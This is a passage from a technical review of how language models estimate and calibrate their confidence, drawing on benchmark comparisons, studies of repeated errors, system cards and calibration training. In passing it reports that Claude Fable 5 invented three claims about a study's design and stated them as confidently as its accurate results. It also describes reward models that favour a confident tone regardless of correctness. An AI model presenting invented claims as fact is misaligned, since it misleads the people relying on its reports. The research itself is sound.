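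Several methods treat the answers as points in a graph, with stronger links between answers that entail each other. The degree method, Deg, measures uncertainty as one minus the average link strength. In the example with groups of six, three and one, if links within a group have strength 1 and all others 0, then 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 100 entries in the table of pairs equal 1, so the uncertainty is 0.54. Another method, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. With the same links it returns 3, the number of groups, and links with strengths between 0 and 1 give fractional values.

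Kernel language entropy gives full weight when one answer implies another and half weight when it neither implies nor contradicts the other. It then spreads these links through the graph, so that two answers also count as similar if both resemble a third, and takes the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. SelfCheckGPT is simpler. It compares the answer the user will see with each sample and averages how strongly the samples contradict it.

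### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography makes dozens of claims, and two samples may agree on some and conflict on others. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times. The researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the claim's questions. Sampling each sentence again would not allow this comparison, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their career.

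They tried this on 150 claims from biographies that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little coverage online. The method ranked true claims above false ones better than P(True) did, and better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But when the 20% most doubtful claims were removed, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The method also needs more computation as the text gets longer, because each claim needs its own questions and each question needs its own samples.

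Wang and Zhang describe an alternative that needs less computation. It samples several complete texts, lists all their claims and links each claim to the texts that support it. Claims near the centre of this network tend to be true, and those at the edge are more doubtful.

### Which methods hold up?

Wang and Zhang compared 24 uncertainty estimation methods that need only a model's text output. They tested the methods on four models (two small Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation) call for free-text answers. The fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, is a multiple-choice test built around popular misconceptions. Methods based on repeated sampling drew five answers per question.

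| Method | Answers generated per question | AUROC, free text | ECE, free text | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 |
| The same, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.782 | 0.135 | not tested |
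| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.783 | 0.151 | not tested |
| SteerConf | several | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 |

In three of the rows, the sixth answer is the one being judged, and the model writes it at a low temperature. SteerConf collects the model's stated confidence under prompts that call for more or less caution, and lowers the resulting confidence if the answers or the stated confidence levels vary.

On free text, semantic entropy did slightly worse than a single query that asks the model to divide 100% among several candidate answers and "none of the above". Its newer variants improved AUROC by about 0.02, and the differences between the best of them are too small to matter. Sampling the stated probabilities five times, which combines the two kinds of evidence, raised AUROC by 0.05 and gave the best average calibration. The ECE figures for semantic entropy and its variants are less informative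 because they depend on a curve that Wang and Zhang fitted to 50 questions.

Sampling improved calibration in some cases and worsened it in others. GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA, and its stated confidence after reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.010. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because a few stray answers pulled the confidence below the accuracy. The larger Qwen3 model was right on barely a third of the HotpotQA questions, and sampling cut its ECE from 0.58 to 0.27.

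In the strongest method on the multiple-choice test, the model wrote a case for each option and then compared them. This method reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang attribute the gap to the use of the known options, but the choice of test may also contribute, since a model that has learned a popular misconception will tend to repeat it.

Ou, Liang and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming in a second comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). Deg and EigV did best overall, but the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Both studies support Deg as a default when only sampled answers are available, although EigV was no better than average in Wang and Zhang's tests.

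### When several answers are right

Disagreement is a poor sign of error when a question has many correct answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives eight different correct answers equally often, its semantic entropy is 3 bits.

*Why Don't You Know?* measures the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version that accepts any of several, and an ambiguous version that can't be answered without clarification. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.847 on questions with one right answer to 0.648 on those with several for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 0.731 to 0.620 for GPT-4.1. Two smaller models showed almost no change, perhaps because they had learned only one of the valid answers and kept repeating it. If so, semantic entropy gets worse at detecting errors as a model learns more.

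Ambiguous questions can instead make a model's answers more consistent. If a user asks when the war ended without saying which war, a model may answer 1945 every time and so appear certain. The five models in the main experiment almost never asked what the user meant. Three never did, and the highest rate was 3.5%. Their uncertainty was typically lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong.

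Newer reasoning models had the same problems. With GPT-5.6, counting the groups of answers ranked errors moderately well when a question had one right answer, but slightly worse than chance when it had several. A labelling scheme based on disagreement would ask people to review many questions with several right answers, such as naming a desert animal, where there was nothing to correct. It would also miss questions where the model had guessed what the user meant.

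### When a model repeats its mistake

Measures of disagreement fail most seriously when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all ten sampled answers are "Adams", the semantic entropy is zero and the vote share is 100%, just as they would be if all ten were correct. More samples won't reveal the error, because they only measure the model's distribution of answers more precisely.

Farquhar and colleagues were explicit about this limit. They aimed only at errors that change from one sample to the next, which they called confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D. (Some later authors use "confabulation" for the opposite, an error that persists.)

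Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these repeated errors affect error detection. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

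That collapse follows partly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which selects errors with almost no entropy. Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on these errors, which is more telling. P(True) scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on inconsistent errors but between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. The best scores on self-consistent errors, 0.75 to 0.86, came from probes trained and tested on the same dataset, though these probes also did better on inconsistent errors.

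Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. As models improve, sampling therefore misses a larger share of their remaining errors. Wang and Zhang's trivia results fit this pattern. Semantic entropy had an AUROC above 0.8 for the two Qwen3 models but only 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.71 for GPT-5-mini, which were far more accurate. On HotpotQA, however, semantic entropy worked better for DeepSeek-V3.2 than for either Qwen3 model, so the trend isn't universal.

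Reasoning before answering appears to make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tested giving more weight to votes that the model is confident in, and found no reliable gain in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. However, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites earlier work in which such weighting matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples.

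Agreement among repeated answers is least useful for the answers a model is surest of. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement (self-consistency) distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the next-token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the probabilities still showed some uncertainty that the repeated answers didn't.

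Rephrasing a question can expose some errors that a model repeats. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Some wrong answers became right under at least one of these conditions, and others never did. Typically, fewer than one in five paraphrases fixed even a fixable error. A majority vote would therefore usually keep the error, but the disagreement among answers would still show that something was wrong. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors as fixable or not.

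Another option is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap may be larger elsewhere. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites an audit by Ding that found confident errors recurring across models from different companies.

### The errors that labellers never see

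Any scheme that sends only uncertain cases to people inherits this blind spot. Imagine a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On 700 questions all its samples agree, and 80 of those answers are wrong. On the other 300 the samples vary, and 120 of the answers are wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

If people check all 300 cases where the answers vary, they find 120 errors, a rate of 40%, compared with 20% for questions drawn at random. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it misses the 80 repeated errors, and more checking of the varied cases won't uncover them.

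The effect on calibration is worse. The vote share gives the 700 unanimous answers a confidence of 100%, but their accuracy is about 89%. None of the 300 labels gives direct evidence about that gap. Training on them might correct some of the repeated errors, but the labels would not show whether it had.

If people checked 100 unanimous answers drawn at random, they would find about 11 errors, enough to reveal the gap and estimate accuracy to within roughly six percentage points. Most of those labels would only confirm correct answers, and a rule that looks for disagreement would never choose any of the 100 for checking.

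## How well calibrated are current models, and what does preference training do to them?

The amount of miscalibration for human labels to correct depends on the model and the task. In two studies from the autumn of 2026, average confidence ranged from 8 percentage points below accuracy to 51 points above it. One model's gap between confidence and accuracy was 1 point on an easy quiz and 19 points on harder work.

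### Short questions

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. A quarter involve picturing a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

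A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

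One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each, and scored 0.105. Two models did slightly better, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right while the volunteer got 70.5%. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying the confidence from answer to answer improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. So the volunteer was considerably better at judging which answers to trust, perhaps because a person who has just looked something up knows whether the search succeeded.

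ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. That is thin evidence, since its score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 both round to 0.103. The five models that did worse than random guessing, some with reasonable accuracy, make the point better.

### The same confidence on easy and hard work

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested longer tasks. Six models from six companies acted as financial analysts and searched a folder of invented filings, memos and minutes to answer 41 questions. They answered each question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, and in the "buried" condition it also held many irrelevant ones. Most of the models also took an easier quiz that involved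 reading values off charts.

| Model | Task | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | +1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Folder, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Folder, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | +19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Chart quiz | 89.3% | 97.1% | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Folder, clean | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Folder, buried | 88.2% | 80.5% | +8 |
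| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chart quiz | 97.8% | 84.3% | +14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average whatever the task, which almost exactly matched its accuracy on the chart quiz. In the clean condition, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, although its accuracy fell from 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups to 67% on those that needed five. Its stated confidence was therefore almost useless for identifying the harder questions.

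Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. In the clean condition, its answers in the top band (90% or more) had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. Answers in the next band down had an average confidence of 86% but were right 65% of the time, though there were only 20 of them. Across Sánchez's four confidence bands, Fable 5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05 in the clean condition and 0.10 in the buried one, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

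Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench but was overconfident by 14 points when reading charts. People who rely on a model's confidence therefore have reason to check it on the kinds of questions they ask.

The gaps for the folder tasks are probably somewhat too large, because Sánchez's grader marked some right answers wrong when they were in an unexpected form, such as a different date format. Accepting these forms changed 46 of almost 1,500 answers from wrong to right. If those answers were spread evenly, each gap would shrink by about three points, and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be clearly overconfident. Other results are more sensitive to grading. In the buried condition, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80% under the original grading, but only about 50% did under a provisional regrading.

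A single confidence figure for an answer can also hide differences in accuracy between its parts. While Sánchez was preparing the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results but invented three claims about the study's design, and it presented both in the same tone.

### Predicting which conjectures a model can solve

A model can also estimate its chances of success before it attempts a task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. They told it to include only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model then worked on all of them for almost three weeks, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verified its solutions. Khaitan and colleagues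 removed 13 conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, leaving 87.

| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implies solving about 54 of the open conjectures, but it solved nine. The forecasts had an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Often the model had reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement that it then couldn't prove, as happened with its one forecast of 90%.

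The forecasts were still informative about which conjectures would be solved. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more had a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the conjectures given the highest forecasts. The size of this advantage is uncertain, however, because with only nine successes the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. Even that assumes the problems are independent, but two of the nine solutions shared one argument and three shared another.

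The selection of conjectures probably makes the model look worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated on a list of the conjectures it rated most likely. But a forecaster that overrates some conjectures and underrates others would look overconfident, because the overrated ones get onto the list and the underrated ones don't. Only very large errors of this kind would produce a gap of 51 points.

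### What system cards measure

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the results of its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test on factual questions without web access. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is the share of correct replies minus the share of incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

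Under this scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The test therefore gives some information about behaviour around that threshold, but it treats an answer given at 60% confidence the same as one given at 99%. The score also combines how much a model knows with how well it holds back when it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on an index of this kind but fifteenth on the part that measures how often a model admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly. So a model can state fairly accurate confidence when asked, as Fable 5 did for Sánchez, and still answer many questions that it should have declined.

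OpenAI takes its hallucination tests from conversations that users have flagged, as described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. These cases come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice, and a confidently stated error is easy to miss.

In its November 2026 card for the next version, Anthropic describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an exercise with teams of scientists, the model had overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. This is calibration in a looser sense. Outside studies provide more useful figures on calibration in the strict sense than any of these tests.

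### Before and after post-training

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made it less so. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and took the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. They ran the post-trained models both with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. The figures below are averages over the six models.

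| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training made the models more accurate and much worse calibrated, and the chat format added a little to both effects. Asking the models for their confidence, in numbers or in words, led to the same conclusion.

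The damage to calibration varied a lot between models. In plain text, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, while the smallest Gemma model's rose from 0.062 to 0.384. Some part of the training recipe, or the size of the model, evidently makes a large difference.

This comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from preference training, because post-training also includes an earlier step, training on example responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chiwei Zhu and colleagues that identified that step, along with synthetic data, as a main cause. There are still good reasons to expect preference training to contribute.

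### Assured answers and sharper probabilities

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the kind of data developers use to train reward models, human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Leng and colleagues found in the same year that reward models often favour highly confident responses, whether or not those responses are right.

If a reward model gives two points for a correct answer and one for a confident tone, sounding confident earns the extra point whether or not the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then removes hedges from correct and incorrect answers alike. Preventing this requires a reward that scores confident errors lower than hedged ones.

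A taste for assurance explains a model's tone better than it explains the probability of an option's letter. For that, the more likely cause is the way reinforcement learning sharpens the whole distribution of answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before preference training, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$. The model that does best under this trade-off is

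$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40% on a set of questions, and A is right on 60% of them. If the reward model scores A one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and A's probability rises to 92%. The effect on calibration depends on the reward model. If it scores A higher on every question, perhaps because A is the more typical reply, A is still right only 60% of the time and the trained model is 32 percentage points overconfident. If it scores the right answer higher on each question, training favours B where B is right, and accuracy rises along with confidence.

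Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which a model stops giving any weight to alternatives that may be correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025) named it preference collapse.

Raising the temperature restores the starting model's probabilities exactly if the reward is a positive multiple of that model's log-probability, $r=c\log\pi_0$. The formula then gives $\pi\propto\pi_0^{\,1+c/\beta}$, which is the starting model at a lower temperature. Real rewards also depend on other things, so changing the temperature will probably repair only part of the damage.

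### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU they did this for all four options of each question, so many of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have chosen.

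When the answer was in the assistant's turn, average confidence was 16 points higher when measured by P(True), 18 points higher when the model gave a percentage and 27 points higher when it picked from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence up by 8, 11 and 22 points. But ECE hardly changed for the larger Qwen3 model on school mathematics.

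Only one of the four options can be right, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

Chat models are known for agreeing with their users, which would produce the opposite pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model in effect treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Part of the difference could also come from the wording of the prompts, since one used "your answer" and the other "the answer". Anthropic measured a related but much weaker bias when Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour. Its scores were 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when the prompt attributed a transcript to Claude.

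The finding suggests that software could correct this bias by moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence level. This needs no training and works on closed models. But the bias raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so removing it mainly lowers overall confidence. The ranking of answers by confidence may hardly change, in which case the same answers would still go to human reviewers first.

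### Underconfident models

Post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench. On Sánchez's chart quiz, Fable 5 was underconfident by 8 points, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max by 6 and xAI's Grok 4.6 by 5.

Easy tests make underconfidence more likely. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three points, while any ordinary caution counts as underconfidence. The chart quiz is therefore weaker evidence of underconfidence than ConfidenceBench, whose questions were harder. On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right considerably more often. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

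All these models had been through post-training, so overconfidence is a common but not inevitable result of it. Developers may also have started to correct for overconfidence. In any case, subtracting a fixed amount from stated confidence would be a mistake. Subtracting 16 points would have roughly corrected GPT-5.6 Sol in the clean condition, but left Fable 5 underconfident by 24 points on the chart quiz. Underconfidence also wastes reviewers' time if every answer below a set confidence goes to a person, because too many correct answers get sent for review.

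### Using the pretrained model as a reference

If a pretrained model is well calibrated, it can help correct the confidence of its post-trained version without human labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. A $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Researchers normally fit $\tau$ to graded answers, but Luo and colleagues choose the value that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's on unlabeled questions.

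Doing this on every question overcorrects. Suppose a question has two options, and the pretrained model gives A 60% while the post-trained model prefers B. No temperature can make the post-trained model prefer A, so the closest match is 50% for each, which pushes $\tau$ towards infinity. But the post-trained model is usually more accurate, so 50% may well be too low for its answer. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

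With this rule, the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B across the 57 subjects of MMLU fell from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels reduced it only to 0.098, probably because it had to fit a separate temperature for each subject from few labels. The reference can also be another developer's model. On medical exam questions, using the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070.

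It is a little surprising that this works so well. Two models are more likely to be right when they agree, so even if the pretrained model is calibrated over all questions, its confidence should be too low on the questions where they agree. The post-trained model is presumably less accurate on the other questions, so its confidence may be too high there, and the two errors may partly cancel when the same temperature is used for all questions.

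Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, worked out when a reference model is certain to help. In their example, one model forecasts a 10% chance that an investment will double in half of the cases and a 70% chance in the other half. A second model, which is calibrated, always forecasts 50%, so the investment must double in 50% of cases. The first model's forecasts average only 40%, so we can tell without seeing any outcomes that at least one of its two forecasts must be wrong.

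The method of Kong and colleagues makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. If the measure of error is the Brier score, it raises the two forecasts to 20% and 80%. Let $a$ and $b$ be the true rates in the two halves, so that $a+b=1$. The Brier score then improves by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(a-0.1)^2-(a-0.2)^2+(b-0.7)^2-(b-0.8)^2\bigr]=0.1(a+b)-0.09=0.01$$

The gain is the same whatever the two rates are. For models that report full probability distributions, Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two sets of forecasts can't both be calibrated. If both can be calibrated, as when the first model in the example forecasts 30% and 70%, the reference offers no guaranteed gain, even though the first model may still be badly wrong.

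In tests on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, with the pretrained version as the reference, the method cut ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. It kept the post-trained models' accuracy, and the models don't need the reference after the correction. Kong and colleagues also describe BaseCal, another label-free method. In its simplest form, the pretrained model scores the post-trained model's responses.

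All of this depends on the reference model being better calibrated on the questions at hand, which unlabelled data can't establish. Kong and colleagues suggest checking this with a small labelled set. A pretrained reference model has also learned from the same text as its successor, so if both have learned the same false claim, the reference will tend to support it.

Still, if a temperature chosen without labels can work as well as one fitted to graded answers, people's time is better spent providing information the pretrained model lacks, such as corrections to errors it shares with the preference-trained model.

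## Does training on graded answers improve calibration?

In nearly every published experiment, training on graded answers has made confidence more accurate on questions like those in the training data. The gains on other kinds of questions are smaller and less dependable. Researchers have used the grades to fit a separate predictor of whether an answer is right, to train the model's own stated confidence, and to rescale scores the model already produces.

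### A predictor trained on 20,000 grades

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fitted predictors to six open models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They trained the predictors on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension.

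The grading was automated. For multiple-choice questions, software compared the model's choice with the answer key. For free-text questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and classified the two answers as matching or not. When Kapoor and colleagues graded a sample from five subjects themselves, their estimates of a model's accuracy differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by almost 15 in anatomy and elementary mathematics. A predictor that matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades perfectly could therefore still be miscalibrated against human grades.

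They compared three designs:

- A probe, here a small neural network, takes the activations of the model's last layer as input. The model itself doesn't change.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model and freezes the rest. Training can then change the activations as well as the probe.
- LoRA with a prompt adds a written question about whether the answer is correct. The probability of the reply that means "yes" is the confidence, much as in P(True).

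The original model still writes the answers and the adapted copy only judges them, so any gain in calibration must come from better judgement of the answers.

Training can move the adapted copy far from the original, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for changes in its token probabilities. The penalty reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the six models from 0.299 to 0.108, but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Drift from the original therefore seems to make a predictor's confidence much less accurate while barely affecting how well it ranks answers.

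On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, even the probe beat the methods that used no grades. When Kapoor and colleagues removed the options and asked for free-text answers, only LoRA with a prompt did well. Sampling ten answers gave good calibration in the free-text test but ranked the answers poorly.

They also varied the number of labels, from 200 to the full set. About 1,000 were enough to beat the methods without training. More labels kept helping, but each one added less after about 5,000.

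### What the predictor learns

A predictor could do well just by learning which topics are hard. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training set with incorrect options but kept the original grades, so only the questions carried useful information. The resulting predictor did about as well as a probe and much worse than one trained on the real answers, so difficulty explains much of the success but not all of it. Mistral 7B also ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did, which fits what Ashuach and colleagues later found, that a model's own activations usually give no advantage.

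The training set contained almost no social science, yet the predictors did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects. They also gave lower confidence on questions that have no answer. Programming, which was absent from the training set, was a harder test. The models attempted 62 easy programming problems, and the table compares the trained predictor with asking the model whether its solution is right.

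| Model | Solved | ECE, asking | ECE, trained | AUROC, asking | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

The ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. Llama 2 7B solved just two problems, so its AUROC means little. Similarly, the ranking of Pinocchio, the external predictor built by Hayes and colleagues, carried over to new models much better than its calibration did.

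The benefit also seems limited to the predictor's output. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, trained models by Kapoor and colleagues' method but measured uncertainty from token probabilities and sampled answers, with mixed results. On CoQA, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.632 to 0.657 for Llama 2 7B but fell from 0.640 to 0.560 for Llama 2 13B. For a model trained this way, it therefore makes sense to use the predictor's output, since the model's other uncertainty scores may not improve.

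Kapoor and colleagues also tested the confidence scores on 181 people, with about 20 per condition. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Those who saw the trained confidence scores agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high, while those who saw random numbers mostly ignored them. The trained scores helped the weakest participants most and had little effect on average accuracy. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, so they could also learn how much to trust the model without using the scores.

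### Why a right-or-wrong grade is enough

A grade shows whether one answer was right, not what its chance of being right was. Training can still recover that chance if it uses a suitable penalty. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$. Its average Brier penalty is

$$0.6(1-c)^2+0.4c^2=(c-0.6)^2+0.24$$

If a model's answers are right 60% of the time and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.33. Stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability always gives a higher one.

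Some plausible penalties fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is $0.6(1-c)+0.4c=0.6-0.2c$. The average penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so a model would learn to state 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The log penalty, $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is proper. Unlike the Brier penalty, it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%.

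Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier penalty directly to stated confidence. Their model writes an answer and then a number from 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the probability that it writes the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Training on 2,000 graded answers from HotpotQA lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on new HotpotQA questions from 0.480 to 0.041. On four other datasets, the model's average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125, and its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.658.

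The gains varied between models. On HotpotQA, the same training cut the ECE of Ministral 8B from 0.677 to 0.103, but that of Qwen2.5 7B only from 0.631 to 0.421. All three models were trained with the same proper scoring rule, which rewards honest confidence, so the rule alone doesn't guarantee good calibration if training fails to reach the confidence it favours.
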